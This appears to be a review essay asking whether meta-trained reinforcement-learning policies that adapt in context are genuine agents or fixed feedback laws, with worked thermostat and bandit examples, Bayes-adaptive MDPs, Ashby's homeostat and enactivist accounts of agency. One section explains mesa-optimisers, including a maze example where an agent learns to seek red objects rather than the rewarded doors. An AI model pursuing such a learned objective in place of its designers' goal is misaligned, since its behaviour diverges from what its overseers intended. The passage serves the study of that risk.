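Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and split it into three conditions. They say a system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes so that it does at least as well as before. Thermostats fail the last two conditions. Systems that meet all three can do so to different degrees, as this summary of their examples shows.

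| System | Basis for its actions | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Current temperature | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Estimated state of the car and its surroundings | Effects of steering and braking | Through context |
| Robotic gripper | Estimated position of the object | Effects of its grip and movements | By updating its parameters |
| Language model | Context of the session | Correlations between prompts and responses | Through context |
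| Human | Flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives | By reflecting on how to learn |

By these definitions, a meta-trained policy with frozen weights would base its actions on a stored state and adapt through context. Miehling and colleagues rank this form of adaptation below updating parameters, but the ranking is a poor guide to speed, since RL² adapts faster than MAML.

It is harder to establish whether such a policy has a model of outcomes. The one-line rule for two levers changes its behaviour when the payouts swap, but it records only one pull. More complicated policies can also behave well without much knowledge of what their actions do. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that two systems can prefer the same action, or fit the same one-step prediction target, while disagreeing about what an action directly affects, in which circumstances, or after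 what delay. It proposes freezing what a system has learned and then querying it about these things as a test. Behaviour in familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence for the second condition.

Designers can avoid the uncertainty by building a record of outcomes into the agent's memory. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot policy with fixed parameters that chooses its next actions using a context made up of interaction records. Each record contains what the robot saw, what it did, and how the scene then changed. In an RL² network, researchers would have to find any such knowledge in the hidden state.

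Functional agency is also narrower than the word "agency" may suggest. Miehling and colleagues describe it as autonomy in means rather than ends. The controller trained on reversed heaters can discover how to warm a room, but it can't choose whether the room should be warm.

### An optimiser inside the network

Another argument for a change of kind is that the trained network may itself carry out a search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who looked for a good design was one. A training algorithm is also an optimiser, and it may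 produce a network that does its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. They wrote that the experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues seemed closer to producing one than any other machine learning research at the time.

They use a simple model to explain why varied tasks might lead to mesa-optimisers. An environment has $N$ kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different policy. The training algorithm can apply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend $f(x)$ of these bits on producing a network that performs $x$ bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs. The rest must be divided among the $N$ situations, whereas the network can apply all of its own $x$ bits to whichever situation it faces. Each situation therefore receives

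$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. To see the effect, take $P = 10{,}000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. With two situations, the best value of $x$ is 1, and it adds half a bit to the 5,000 that each situation would get from training alone. With 1,000 situations, training alone supplies only 10 bits to each, while a network that does all the optimisation itself supplies 100. The assumption that tuning for one situation is useless in every other favours this result, because real families of tasks have a lot in common. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it a toy model. They add that memory makes mesa-optimisation easier, since a recurrent network can store intermediate results and continue a computation over several steps.

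But a network can adapt without meeting their definition of an optimiser. In the version of Harlow's experiment with photographs, "choose the picture that was right last time" is enough from the second trial on. Following that rule requires neither a search through alternatives nor an explicit objective. Conversely, a chess program that searches through possible moves is an optimiser even if it learns nothing from one game to the next. Learning within an episode and internal search are therefore separate properties. Researchers would have to look inside a network to establish that it searches. The definition is also unsettled; Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define".

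If a meta-trained network did search internally, it would differ from a thermostat in a way that matters for safety, because its objective might not be the one its designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek red things instead. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the agent might navigate skilfully to a red object rather than a door.

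The evidence that meta-trained networks plan is weak. The AI safety company Conjecture reviews it in a blog post whose title makes a much broader claim. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) cites behavioural signs of planning in trained agents and a possible parallel with the human prefrontal cortex, but relies most on a theoretical result by Ortega and colleagues. According to this result, a policy trained by RL² approximates

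$$P(a_t \mid h_t) = \int P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)\, P(\psi \mid h_t)\, d\psi$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $\psi$ is the hidden task, and $P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ is the best one if the task is $\psi$. A network could approximate the integral by imagining a few likely tasks, predicting the consequences of different actions in each, and choosing the action that does best overall. That would resemble planning.

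The bandit with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 shows why the network need not do this. After the left arm pays once, it is the better arm with probability 0.9. Under a literal reading of the formula, the policy chooses left nine times in ten, which earns 0.756 on average. Always choosing left earns 0.82, so training for reward favours that, and a running tally is enough to work out which arm to choose. Conjecture accepts that networks might learn such shortcuts.

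### Does ordinary reinforcement learning produce inner learners?

Conjecture claims more broadly that inner learners appear under the normal conditions of RL training, and it lists four requirements for them. The agent's observations must correlate with reward and with its past actions, so that the network can estimate whether what it did brought it closer to something valuable. The agent also needs a persistent memory to refine this estimate over time. It must train on a distribution of tasks, because with only one task it could learn a fixed sequence of actions.

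The first three conditions are common. In most games and robotics environments, agents can see their progress and the effects of their actions. Capable agents often have a memory, and an agent without one can sometimes use its surroundings instead. Conjecture argues that the fourth condition is common too, since even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the starting position, the initial state of the memory, or the agent's own moves vary at random. It calls this argument "admittedly somewhat pedantic".

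That is where the claim is weakest. In a maze whose layout never changes, with a camera that always shows the agent where it is, a fixed rule from image to action is the best policy even if the starting position varies. Random moves only change the agent's position, which is visible, and a randomly initialised memory contains noise that the agent can ignore. None of this variation creates pressure for outer training to produce a learner. Learning helps only if something hidden differs between episodes, lasts long enough to be worth finding out, and calls for different behaviour.

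Some cases fall in between. If the camera image doesn't reveal the agent's starting position, the agent needs its memory to work out where it is. But it is locating itself in a maze it already knows, much as a thermostat can compare two successive readings to detect whether a room is warming or cooling.

Conjecture also goes too far in calling RL² "pretty much inevitable" in most interesting settings. Wang and colleagues designed their version of Harlow's experiment to produce this kind of learning, yet even with the best settings, fewer than half of their networks reached top performance. Some of the others may have learned a weaker procedure, but the four conditions still make an inner learner possible rather than guaranteed.

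A more modest version of the claim is well supported. Ordinary RL experiments can vary something hidden from the agent even when nobody intends to train an agent that learns within an episode. For example, Mirowski and colleagues were studying navigation when they trained a maze network that got faster at finding its goal within an episode. Recent surveys also classify policies by what they do. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a recurrent policy may count as learning in context if its hidden state implements fast adaptation. Moeini and colleagues look for performance that improves as information about the task accumulates in the context.

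If in-context adaptation is a change of kind, the boundary is between trained policies that adapt to what their actions turn out to do and those that don't, rather than between meta-RL and RL as methods. Researchers have to test a policy to find out which kind it is. Two heating controllers could have the same network design and training algorithm and still fall on opposite sides, because one had trained in a single house and the other in thousands.

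## The case that it is still a fixed feedback law

A heating controller trained in thousands of houses may cope with a reversed heater while one trained in a single house does not, but neither changes its rule after training. Each computes its next action from its observation and memory, using a function that its weights fix in advance. On the deflationary view, both are therefore feedback controllers, and the one that adapts just responds to more than the present temperature.

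### The argument over Botvinick's networks

Rohin Shah put this view bluntly in a 2020 LessWrong discussion. The post under discussion summarised an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, about the work on the prefrontal cortex. Botvinick's group was apparently surprised that their networks became reinforcement learners themselves. The post's writer was alarmed and took the result as tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimisers.

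Shah replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". If the better arm of a bandit varies from episode to episode, the best policy has to base its choices on the rewards it has already received. RL often finds policies close to the best one, so we should expect a network that explores first and then settles on the better arm. Shah saw no difference between this and a network that plays Pong by moving the paddle based on where the ball is. He argued that the bandit player only sounds more impressive because AI researchers had long studied bandits and called the programs that solve them learning algorithms.

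The post's writer pointed out that Duan and colleagues, who clearly knew the field, had also described their network as a learning algorithm. Shah accepted the description. He thought it reasonable to say both that the network conditions on its observations and that training produces a separate learning algorithm, and he agreed that the learning happens in the activations, not the weights. He also conceded that the researchers' surprise was evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to RL specialists. But he still didn't think anybody should change their mind about AI because of the result.

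In the same comment, Shah wrote that he couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by deep RL whose policy didn't learn in this sense. But he objected to treating this learning as a discovery, as something beyond a policy responding to what it has seen.

He was equally firm that the experiments gave almost no evidence of internal search, since you can't tell from good behaviour in a bandit task which algorithm produced it. Hubinger agreed that the result was neither new nor informative about the network's internal structure, even though his own paper had called these experiments the closest thing yet to mesa-optimisation. The post's writer remained unconvinced, and found it hard to imagine how a network could find the target in a maze quickly and reliably without doing something that deserves to be called search.

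Another commenter suggested that the network in the photograph task might, nine times in ten, pick the image that had recently given the most reward, and otherwise pick at random. The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought this too simple. Such a rule would need only one unit of memory, but researchers had reported many fluctuating units, and they usually argue that these units track a summary of everything relevant to the best decision. If Gwern is right, the network is more sophisticated than this rule, but it is still a feedback controller, because even the best possible learner is one.

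### Belief as part of the state

Suppose a policy faces one of several tasks and holds a belief state $b$, which gives each task $M$ a probability $b(M)$. It takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and ends up in situation $s'$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

$$b'(M) = \frac{b(M)\,P_M(s', r \mid s, a)}{\sum_{N} b(N)\,P_N(s', r \mid s, a)}$$

Here $P_M(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the task is $M$, and the sum runs over all tasks $N$ in the family. The update raises the probability of tasks that made the outcome likely and lowers the probability of the others. The belief changes at every step according to the same formula.

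The next move is to treat the pair $(s, b)$ as a single, larger state. The policy doesn't know its task, but it can work out how likely each outcome is by averaging over the tasks it might be facing:

$$\bar P(s', r \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s', r \mid s, a)$$

Each outcome leads to a definite new belief. The larger state therefore has known transition probabilities, and the problem of learning an unknown task has become the problem of planning in a known one. The highest expected return from any pair satisfies

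$$V(s, b) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} \bar P(s', r \mid s, b, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s', b')\,\big]$$

and the best action is whichever one achieves the maximum. It depends on $s$ and $b$ and nothing else, so the optimal policy is one unchanging function $\pi^*(s, b)$. (In an episode of fixed length, the number of steps left becomes part of the state too.) Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) describes its optimal policies as the gold standard for exploration, and any other policy as suboptimal for the same objective.

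Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002), the usual citation for this formalism, compares solving such a problem to compiling a program. A computer works out the learning strategy in advance, which is then loaded into an agent. Outer training in meta-RL also works out a strategy in advance, though it only approximates the solution.

The bandit with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 shows what the new description does to the word "learning". Let $d$ be the tally, the number of results that favour the left arm minus the number that favour the right. Each result multiplies the odds by 9, so the probability that the left arm is the good one is

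$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{9^d}{1 + 9^d}$$

The probability that the left arm is the better one is 0.5 when the tally is 0, 0.9 when it is 1 and about 0.988 when it is 2. The best rule is to pull left if the tally is positive, right if it is negative, and either arm if it is zero. The player's average payout rises over the episode from 0.50 per pull to almost 0.90, but the player is still a switch that responds to the tally, with its threshold fixed at zero. Whenever the tally is 2, the next pull pays out with probability 0.89, whether it is the third pull or the ninety-ninth. Average performance rises only because the tally tends to move away from zero as results come in.

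Exploration fits the same description. In the eleven-armed bandit, Wang and colleagues' network gave up immediate reward by pulling the eleventh arm to find out which arm was the target. Whether the optimal policy does this depends on the larger state. When two pulls are left and all ten ordinary arms are equally likely to be the target, pulling the eleventh arm and then the target earns 5.55 on average, against 3.2 for trying ordinary arms. With one pull left, an ordinary arm is the better choice. The optimal policy therefore gives up immediate reward for information with two pulls left but not with one, and it is the same function in both cases.

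This function can rarely be computed exactly. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, by Duff and Barto, calls the optimal learning problem intractable, partly because there are so many possible beliefs. For a bandit with two unrelated arms, the belief depends on how often each arm has succeeded and failed, which allows 176,851 combinations after 100 pulls. With ten arms there are about 5 × 10²¹. The Gittins index is a shortcut for bandits, and Duff and Barto proposed using it to approximate harder problems piece by piece, but there is no equivalent shortcut for learning problems in general.

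A trained network may not track beliefs at all, but the deflationary view doesn't need it to. A frozen network applies the same function to its memory whatever the memory contains, whether it is a Transformer or a recurrent network. Gwern argued in a related thread that the two designs are much alike in this respect, since a recurrent network's hidden state is a compressed record of the history, and a Transformer can recompute any similar summary from the history itself.

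### A thermostat that corrects its own wiring

An adaptive thermostat shows how little machinery adaptation can require. The temperature changes at each step by $g \cdot u$, where $u$ is the controller's output (+1, 0 or −1) and $g$ is the direction in which the heating system works. Normally $g = +1$, but if an electrician has crossed the wires, $g = -1$. The target is 20 degrees and the room starts at 17.

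An ordinary thermostat outputs +1 below the target, −1 above it and 0 at the target. The adaptive version also stores a sign $m$, which starts at +1, and multiplies the ordinary output by it:

$$u = m \cdot \operatorname{sign}(20 - T)$$

If the temperature then moves the opposite way to the one that $m$ implied, the controller reverses $m$. Otherwise it leaves $m$ alone.

| Step | Ordinary rule, normal wiring | Ordinary rule, crossed wiring | Adaptive rule, crossed wiring | Stored sign |
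|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 | +1 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 16 | −1 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 | 17 | −1 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 18 | −1 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 | 19 | −1 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 20 | −1 |

With crossed wiring, the ordinary rule never recovers. The adaptive rule makes one mistake, stores the result, and reaches the target four steps later. It uses one bit of memory and no training to pass the reversed-heater test that Kenton and colleagues' criterion implies.

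The adaptive thermostat is a fixed feedback law on the pair $(T, m)$, as anyone who sees both variables can tell. Someone who watches only the temperature will see a controller that tries something, finds that it doesn't work and changes its approach, and that description is also correct. The old wall thermostat with a gap between its switching points also stores one bit, but only the adaptive thermostat's bit records what its own output does to the room.

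One bit is a crude memory if readings are unreliable. Suppose a draught cools the room by two degrees just as a correctly wired heater warms it by one. The controller reverses its sign, takes a step in the wrong direction and reverses the sign again. A controller that stored the probability of crossed wiring would be steadier. If draughts gave a misleading reading one time in ten, the first reading would move that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, and later readings could reinforce or cancel the change, as in the bandit.

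### Steering and probing

The adaptive thermostat learns only as a side effect of steering towards its target. At 20 degrees it outputs 0, so it gets no information about the wiring. In the early 1960s the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum worked out a theory of what he called dual control, in which the controller uses each output both to steer the system towards its target and to probe how the system responds.

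Suppose the room is at its target of 20 degrees, normal and crossed wiring are equally likely, and the controller has a forecast that a cold spell will lower the temperature by three degrees some steps from now. The aim is to minimize the distance from the target, summed over all steps. A controller that only steers does nothing until the cold spell and then has to guess the wiring. If it guesses right, the room goes through 17, 18 and 19 degrees on its way back, for a total of 6. If it guesses wrong, the room goes through 17, 16, 17, 18 and 19, for a total of 13, so the average is 9.5.

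A dual controller can switch the heater on before the cold spell. The room moves to 19 or 21 degrees, which adds a penalty of 1 and reveals the wiring, and the next output brings it back to 20. When the cold spell comes, the controller makes no mistake, and the total penalty is 1 + 6 = 7. The early output is the best response to the current value of the larger state, which includes the belief about the wiring and the time until the cold spell. It looks wrong to anyone watching only the temperature, because it moves the room away from a target it has already reached.

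Feldbaum's theory of dual control, developed within control engineering decades before meta-RL, covered controllers that give up reward for information. This weakens one argument that meta-trained networks differ in kind from feedback controllers, which is that they can make this trade and a thermostat never does. Exact dual controllers face the same computational barrier that Duff and Barto describe, so engineers usually use approximations. Many adaptive controllers treat their current best estimate as certain, and therefore never act specifically to gain information.

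### Ashby's homeostat

Machines that change their own behaviour after somebody rewires them are older still. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat out of four connected units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet, whose position controlled the current sent to the other units, and a rotary switch with 25 settings, which determined how the unit responded to the currents it received. The switch moved to another setting only when the unit's magnet swung too far from the middle. Ashby took the values for the settings from a table of random numbers, and the four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

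In one demonstration, Ashby reversed a connection between two of the homeostat's units by hand. The arrangement became unstable, and the homeostat kept switching settings until it reached one that was stable with the connection reversed. It had passed a version of the reversed-heater test without a computer or any record of which settings had failed.

This design has two feedback loops. The first runs between the machine and its surroundings and handles ordinary disturbances. The second operates only when an essential variable, such as an animal's body temperature, leaves its safe range. Artificial Human Companions, a blog that explains the design, calls the part that runs the second loop the Selector. It picks a new behaviour at random, keeps it if the variable returns to its range, and otherwise picks again. In lecture slides on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) describes the second loop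 as acting through step functions, quantities that stay constant for long periods and then jump. A jump moves the system from one pattern of behaviour to another that may be stable under the new conditions. Ashby called this ultrastability.

Ashby did not credit his own machine, the homeostat, with an innate tendency to change itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an annotated bibliography, summarises a 1947 paper of his as showing how a system's organisation "can apparently change" if some of its variables are step functions of the others. The change is only apparent because the organisation stays the same when the description includes those variables. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), which introduces a later paper of Ashby's, reports that he considered talk of self-organisation superfluous. In his view, the homeostat's new behaviour came entirely from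 the random switching at the upper level.

The homeostat learns slowly, however, because a failure makes it try another setting at random without indicating which one would work. If one setting in ten is stable, it needs ten attempts on average, regardless of its experience with earlier rewirings. A belief-based controller uses each result to rule out many possibilities at once, and a meta-trained network has the further advantage that outer training has prepared it for the likely ones. All three systems follow fixed laws, despite these large practical differences.

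Conant and Ashby (1970) later proved, under stated assumptions, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. They therefore treated learning as part of regulation. A model in the theorem need only be a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's states. The adaptive thermostat's stored sign qualifies, since it comes to match the direction of the wiring.

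### Reinforcement learning as adaptive control

Some founders of modern RL described their own methods as a kind of control engineering. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) divides control problems into two kinds. In tracking problems, the designer supplies a target or a path and the controller follows it, as a thermostat does. In optimal control problems, the designer supplies only a measure of success, and finding a good path is part of the task. For example, an engineer may be unable to specify how each limb of a walking robot should move but can ask for forward motion without falling over. Adaptive methods were well established for tracking by then, but those for optimal control were rare and needed a lot of computation. Sutton and colleagues offered RL as an alternative that needed less.

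They make a second distinction, between indirect and direct methods. An indirect method estimates a model of the system while it runs, and then calculates from the model what to do. The adaptive thermostat is indirect, because it first determines which way the heater works. A direct method adjusts its behaviour without such a model. The example in the paper is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(x, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the correction

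$$Q(x_k, a_k) \leftarrow Q(x_k, a_k) + \beta_k \big[\, r_k + \gamma \max_a Q(x_{k+1}, a) - Q(x_k, a_k) \,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is an error, the difference between the action's value as the last step suggests it and the current estimate. The gain $\beta_k$ determines how much of the error to correct. This resembles a thermostat, except that it corrects a stored estimate instead of the temperature of a room. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the gain shrinks at a suitable rate. Sutton and colleagues noted that nobody knew how far this guarantee extended to neural networks.

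Q-learning updates its stored values as it runs, so its counterpart in meta-RL is outer training. After training, the frozen network may use its memory to carry out a direct or an indirect method, both familiar to adaptive control engineers. In the two-step task, its hidden state could hold an estimate of which state gives more reward (indirect) or only a preference for left or right (direct).

A robot hand that OpenAI presented in 2019 combines the two traditions. A conventional program worked out how to solve a Rubik's cube, and a recurrent network moved the fingers to turn it. OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation. Because no simulation matches a real hand exactly, OpenAI varied the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties from one episode to the next. No single way of moving the fingers suits all these conditions, so the network had to detect the current conditions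 from how the cube moved.

To test for adaptation, the researchers had the frozen network rotate simulated cubes many times in a row. It became faster over the first few rotations. When they erased its memory partway through, changed the physics, or disabled one of the hand's joints, it slowed down and then sped up again. They described this as emergent meta-learning, but an engineer could equally call it an adaptive controller that nobody explicitly designed. Such a learner gives up generality, as Gwern argued using an earlier version of the hand. The network controlling it probably adapts to an unfamiliar hand several orders of magnitude faster than the training algorithm would, but it would be useless for a video game such as Dota 2, which the same algorithm can also learn.

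### Adaptation without search

An inner learner could also differ from a thermostat by searching through options, as Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers do. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thought their definition of an optimiser left out too much. In *Selection vs Control*, written in response to their work, he separates two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can generate candidates, score each one, and output the best. For example, an algorithm can try millions of designs for an aerial, and the bad designs waste only computing time. A control process has only one run. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns are possible later.

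Demski counts bandits as control problems because the player keeps the payout from each pull, so every decision matters. This holds even though pulling an arm doesn't change how good it is, which means a player could in principle treat the pulls as a series of tests. By this standard, in-context adaptation is control, since the policy earns rewards while it learns what the task is.

Control can involve search but often doesn't. Demski's rough ordering of examples starts with a bottle cap, which has no sensors, followed by a thermostat. Next is a plant, which resembles a very complicated thermostat with no target written down in it. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formula and doesn't compare routes. A chess program performs control because it has to play one game well, but it does so through selection, by examining many possible moves.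 Demski considers the chess program clearly agent-like, but suspects that systems become agent-like somewhere earlier on the scale.

In a later post, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks and called the two possibilities mesa-search and mesa-control. The adaptive thermostat is a case of control, because a single stored sign determines its output and it never compares a plan for normal wiring with a plan for crossed wiring. A network that learnt to keep a tally in the two-armed bandit would also count as control. Demski had at first cited Botvinick's results as significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common. After Shah's criticism he revised this to a small amount of evidence, though thinking it through still left him more worried than before.

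Demski's post also gives an example that supports the deflationary case. A frozen program predicts the weather in a place where rain is more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. After each rainy day the program gives rain a higher probability, and its forecasts for the rainy spell improve. It seems to be learning about rain from examples, but it is applying one fixed probability distribution. If the patterns also vary, so that rain sometimes alternates with sunshine, sometimes comes at random and sometimes follows a cycle, a program that predicts all of this well begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. There is no point in this progression from simple to varied patterns where prediction turns into learning. Demski still thought that a real difference might emerge, because at some level of complexity training could produce a general way of adapting more easily than a separate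 response to every pattern. Shah doubted that there was any sharp boundary and compared the difference to that between "warm water" and "hot water", rather than between water and ice.

Whether a system searches may affect how it fails. One of Hubinger's co-authors suggested, with fairly low confidence, that when inputs are very unusual, a system that searches will still choose options that score well on its objective, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working altogether. However, *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* points out that many feedback controllers work well even when our model of the system isn't quite correct. The thermostat examples support both remarks. An ordinary thermostat copes with a heater weaker than its designer expected, because the next measurement shows that the room is still cold. But if its wires are crossed, it responds to the same measurement by making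 things worse.

### Whether the description excludes anything

The main objection to the deflationary view is that the view applies too easily. For any system whose actions depend on its past, we can define its state as everything it retains from that past. Its behaviour is then a fixed law on that state, possibly with some randomness. This is true of an adaptive thermostat, a meta-trained network and, unless human choices escape the laws of nature, a person. So describing a system as "a fixed feedback law on a larger state" doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a person, and it can't show that a network lacks something that people have.

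A system whose connections keep changing can still be described by a fixed feedback law, if the connections are counted as part of the state and the rule that changes them is the law. This applies to human brains, so their changing connections aren't enough to distinguish people from frozen networks. It also applies to outer training, where the weights become part of the state and the update rule, which stays constant throughout, becomes the law. Sutton and colleagues' account of Q-learning already comes close to this. Anyone who claims that outer training is real learning while the frozen network only responds therefore needs an argument other than that training changes the weights.

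The objection doesn't refute Shah's original point, which was about evidence. Theory predicts that a policy will improve within an episode when the task is hidden, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of a new kind of mechanism. Those who think adaptive agents differ in kind from feedback controllers still need more than the claim that an adaptive policy changes its rule, because a broader description of the agent will always contain a rule that stays the same.

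They can still point to differences between fixed laws. The adaptive thermostat, unlike the ordinary one, has a variable that tracks the effect of its own output. This difference remains in the larger state and is easier to test there, because an experimenter can set the stored sign to the wrong value and watch the controller correct it after one bad step. Control engineers have long distinguished adaptive controllers from ordinary ones on similar grounds, without claiming that either kind departs from its equations.

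Describing an agent as a fixed feedback law also explains more in some cases than in others. Ten pulls of a two-armed bandit with payouts of 0 or 1 can produce 4¹⁰ different histories, which is more than a million. A table listing the right response to each would be a fixed law, but it would give no insight into the player. When the payout probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the tally reduces all those histories to eleven values and still predicts every choice except the ties. The comparison with a thermostat is informative here because a small state and a short rule account for everything that looked like learning. Nobody can do the same for a person. A law exists in principle, but its state would have to include most of the brain, and calling it a feedback controller would not help predict what the person does next. How closely a frozen network resembles a thermostat depends on whether somebody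 can find a similarly short summary of its memory that predicts its actions.

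## The case that an agent needs more than adaptation

Some researchers accept that machines can adapt but deny that they are agents, or doubt that adaptation could show that they are. Few of them were writing about meta-RL, and their criteria come from biology, philosophy and the theory of reinforcement learning, so applying them to a network with frozen weights takes some interpretation.

### Norms that come from within

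The most demanding criteria come from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which traces the mind to how living things sustain themselves. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions by its own norms.

Their examples show what each condition excludes. A cell that takes in sugar by passive diffusion may benefit from the sugar, but it does nothing to cause the uptake. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body but serve none of that person's norms. A kitten needs warmth, but its mother is the one acting when she moves it closer. A bacterium that swims towards food under the control of its own metabolism meets all three conditions.

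A norm, in this sense, is something a system can fail to meet, so the law of gravity is not a norm for planets. A bacterium can fail to find food, and the failure is bad for the bacterium itself, because its chemical reactions and its membrane sustain each other and each would break down without the other. A thermostat can also fail to reach its target, but somebody else set the target, and the thermostat's parts would last just as well if it were never switched on.

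Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. Outer training optimises such a function, the expected return. They also want an agent to benefit or suffer from what it does, in a way that matters for its continued activity. A frozen network keeps the same weights whether or not it finds the target in a maze, and the program clears its memory at the end of the episode either way.

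One objection is that human aims have outside causes too. Evolution gave people hunger, and parents and schools gave them many of their other aims. If aims with outside causes didn't count, nobody would be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that social norms don't arise wholly within the individual, but they say it matters that individuals internalise these norms, act on them, and are affected by succeeding or failing. This answers the objection, but it changes the criterion from where an aim came from to whether the system has something at stake in meeting it.

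Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the stake need not be bodily survival. They suggest that a habit, or the coherence of someone's behaviour, could maintain itself in a similar way. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* takes up this possibility and applies their conditions to groups and to systems made of people and machines. Requiring bodily survival would make the criterion hard to defend, because a hospital patient whose heart and lungs have been replaced by machines does little to stay alive, yet can still decide who should inherit the house.

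A recurrent network could in principle contain something comparable, such as a pattern of activity that would die out unless the network's own actions kept producing the inputs that sustain it. But outer training optimizes return, not the survival of such a pattern, so there is no particular reason to expect one. On this view, learning within an episode does not settle whether a system is an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) goes further and argues that only systems that manufacture themselves can set their own goals, so artificial systems will never be proper agents.

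### A new use for an engine block

A related argument concerns opportunities rather than aims. An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack, or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. For example, knowing that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper doesn't let you deduce that it has sharp corners for cracking coconuts.

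They then argue that a computer program can only work deductively, from objects, properties and operations that somebody defined beforehand. It can combine these in a huge number of ways, but it can't find a use that the definitions don't already imply. Organisms can find such uses, which lets them improvise.

Their test case is a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. If it moves at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to tell that this discovery matters and that moving the block to the left doesn't. If opening the coconut takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one.

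This is a serious problem for a planning program that reasons from a written list of facts about objects, but less clearly one for a network that receives camera images and sends commands to motors. Such a network doesn't need an entry for "coconut cracker". A simple rule generates every possible sequence of motor commands, and any use the robot can make of the block is one of those sequences. The remaining difficulty is finding the right one in a reasonable time.

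Outer training can reduce that difficulty. A network trained on many tasks in which hard corners broke things might try the corner early. Roli and colleagues could object that the training then supplied the relevant property, but their own examples of improvisers, crows and chimpanzees, also start with much that evolution and experience have supplied. The disagreement is then about how far a new use can be from anything in training, which experiments can investigate.

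Roli and colleagues also say that programs have "no freedom from immediacy", because their inputs wholly determine their outputs and the history of their internal organisation contributes nothing. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model's weights and context amount to such a history. The reply works if "inputs" means what the system is receiving now, since the outputs of a policy with memory don't depend on that alone. If "inputs" means everything the system has ever received, Roli and colleagues' claim is close to the deflationary view, and it is unclear why an organism's dependence on its own past would be any freer.

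People who think an agent needs more than adaptation argue that a learning system doesn't choose its goal, even if it discovers things its programmers never thought of, because somebody had to supply the function that scores its performance.

### What is hidden and what is given

Systems differ in how much of a goal the policy can discover for itself. The table compares some of the systems discussed so far with DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a policy trained in generated 3D worlds.

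| System | What the policy receives | What it has to find out | What training has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained with reversed heaters | The temperature | Which way the heater works | The target temperature |
| Two-armed bandit network | The payout from each pull | Which arm pays more often | Higher payouts are better |
| Two-step network | The state it reached and the reward | Which state pays more often | Where each action usually leads |
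| Adaptive Agent | The goal for the episode | In some tasks, the rules | How to act on a stated goal |

During an episode, the bandit network learns only where the reward is. It can seem to be acquiring a goal, because it starts with no preference between the arms that reflects their payouts and ends with a strong preference for one. But once the weights are frozen, a payout is just another input, and outer training has made the network return to arms that produce a 1. If the experimenters changed the rules so that every 1 cost them money, the network would find the arm that cost them the most as efficiently as it found the best arm before.

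One could train a more flexible network by adding a light that shows whether payouts are good or bad in the current episode. The network would then seek payouts in some episodes and avoid them in others. It still couldn't find out that someone had reversed the light's meaning. Another signal could fix that, but the network would have the same problem with the new signal.

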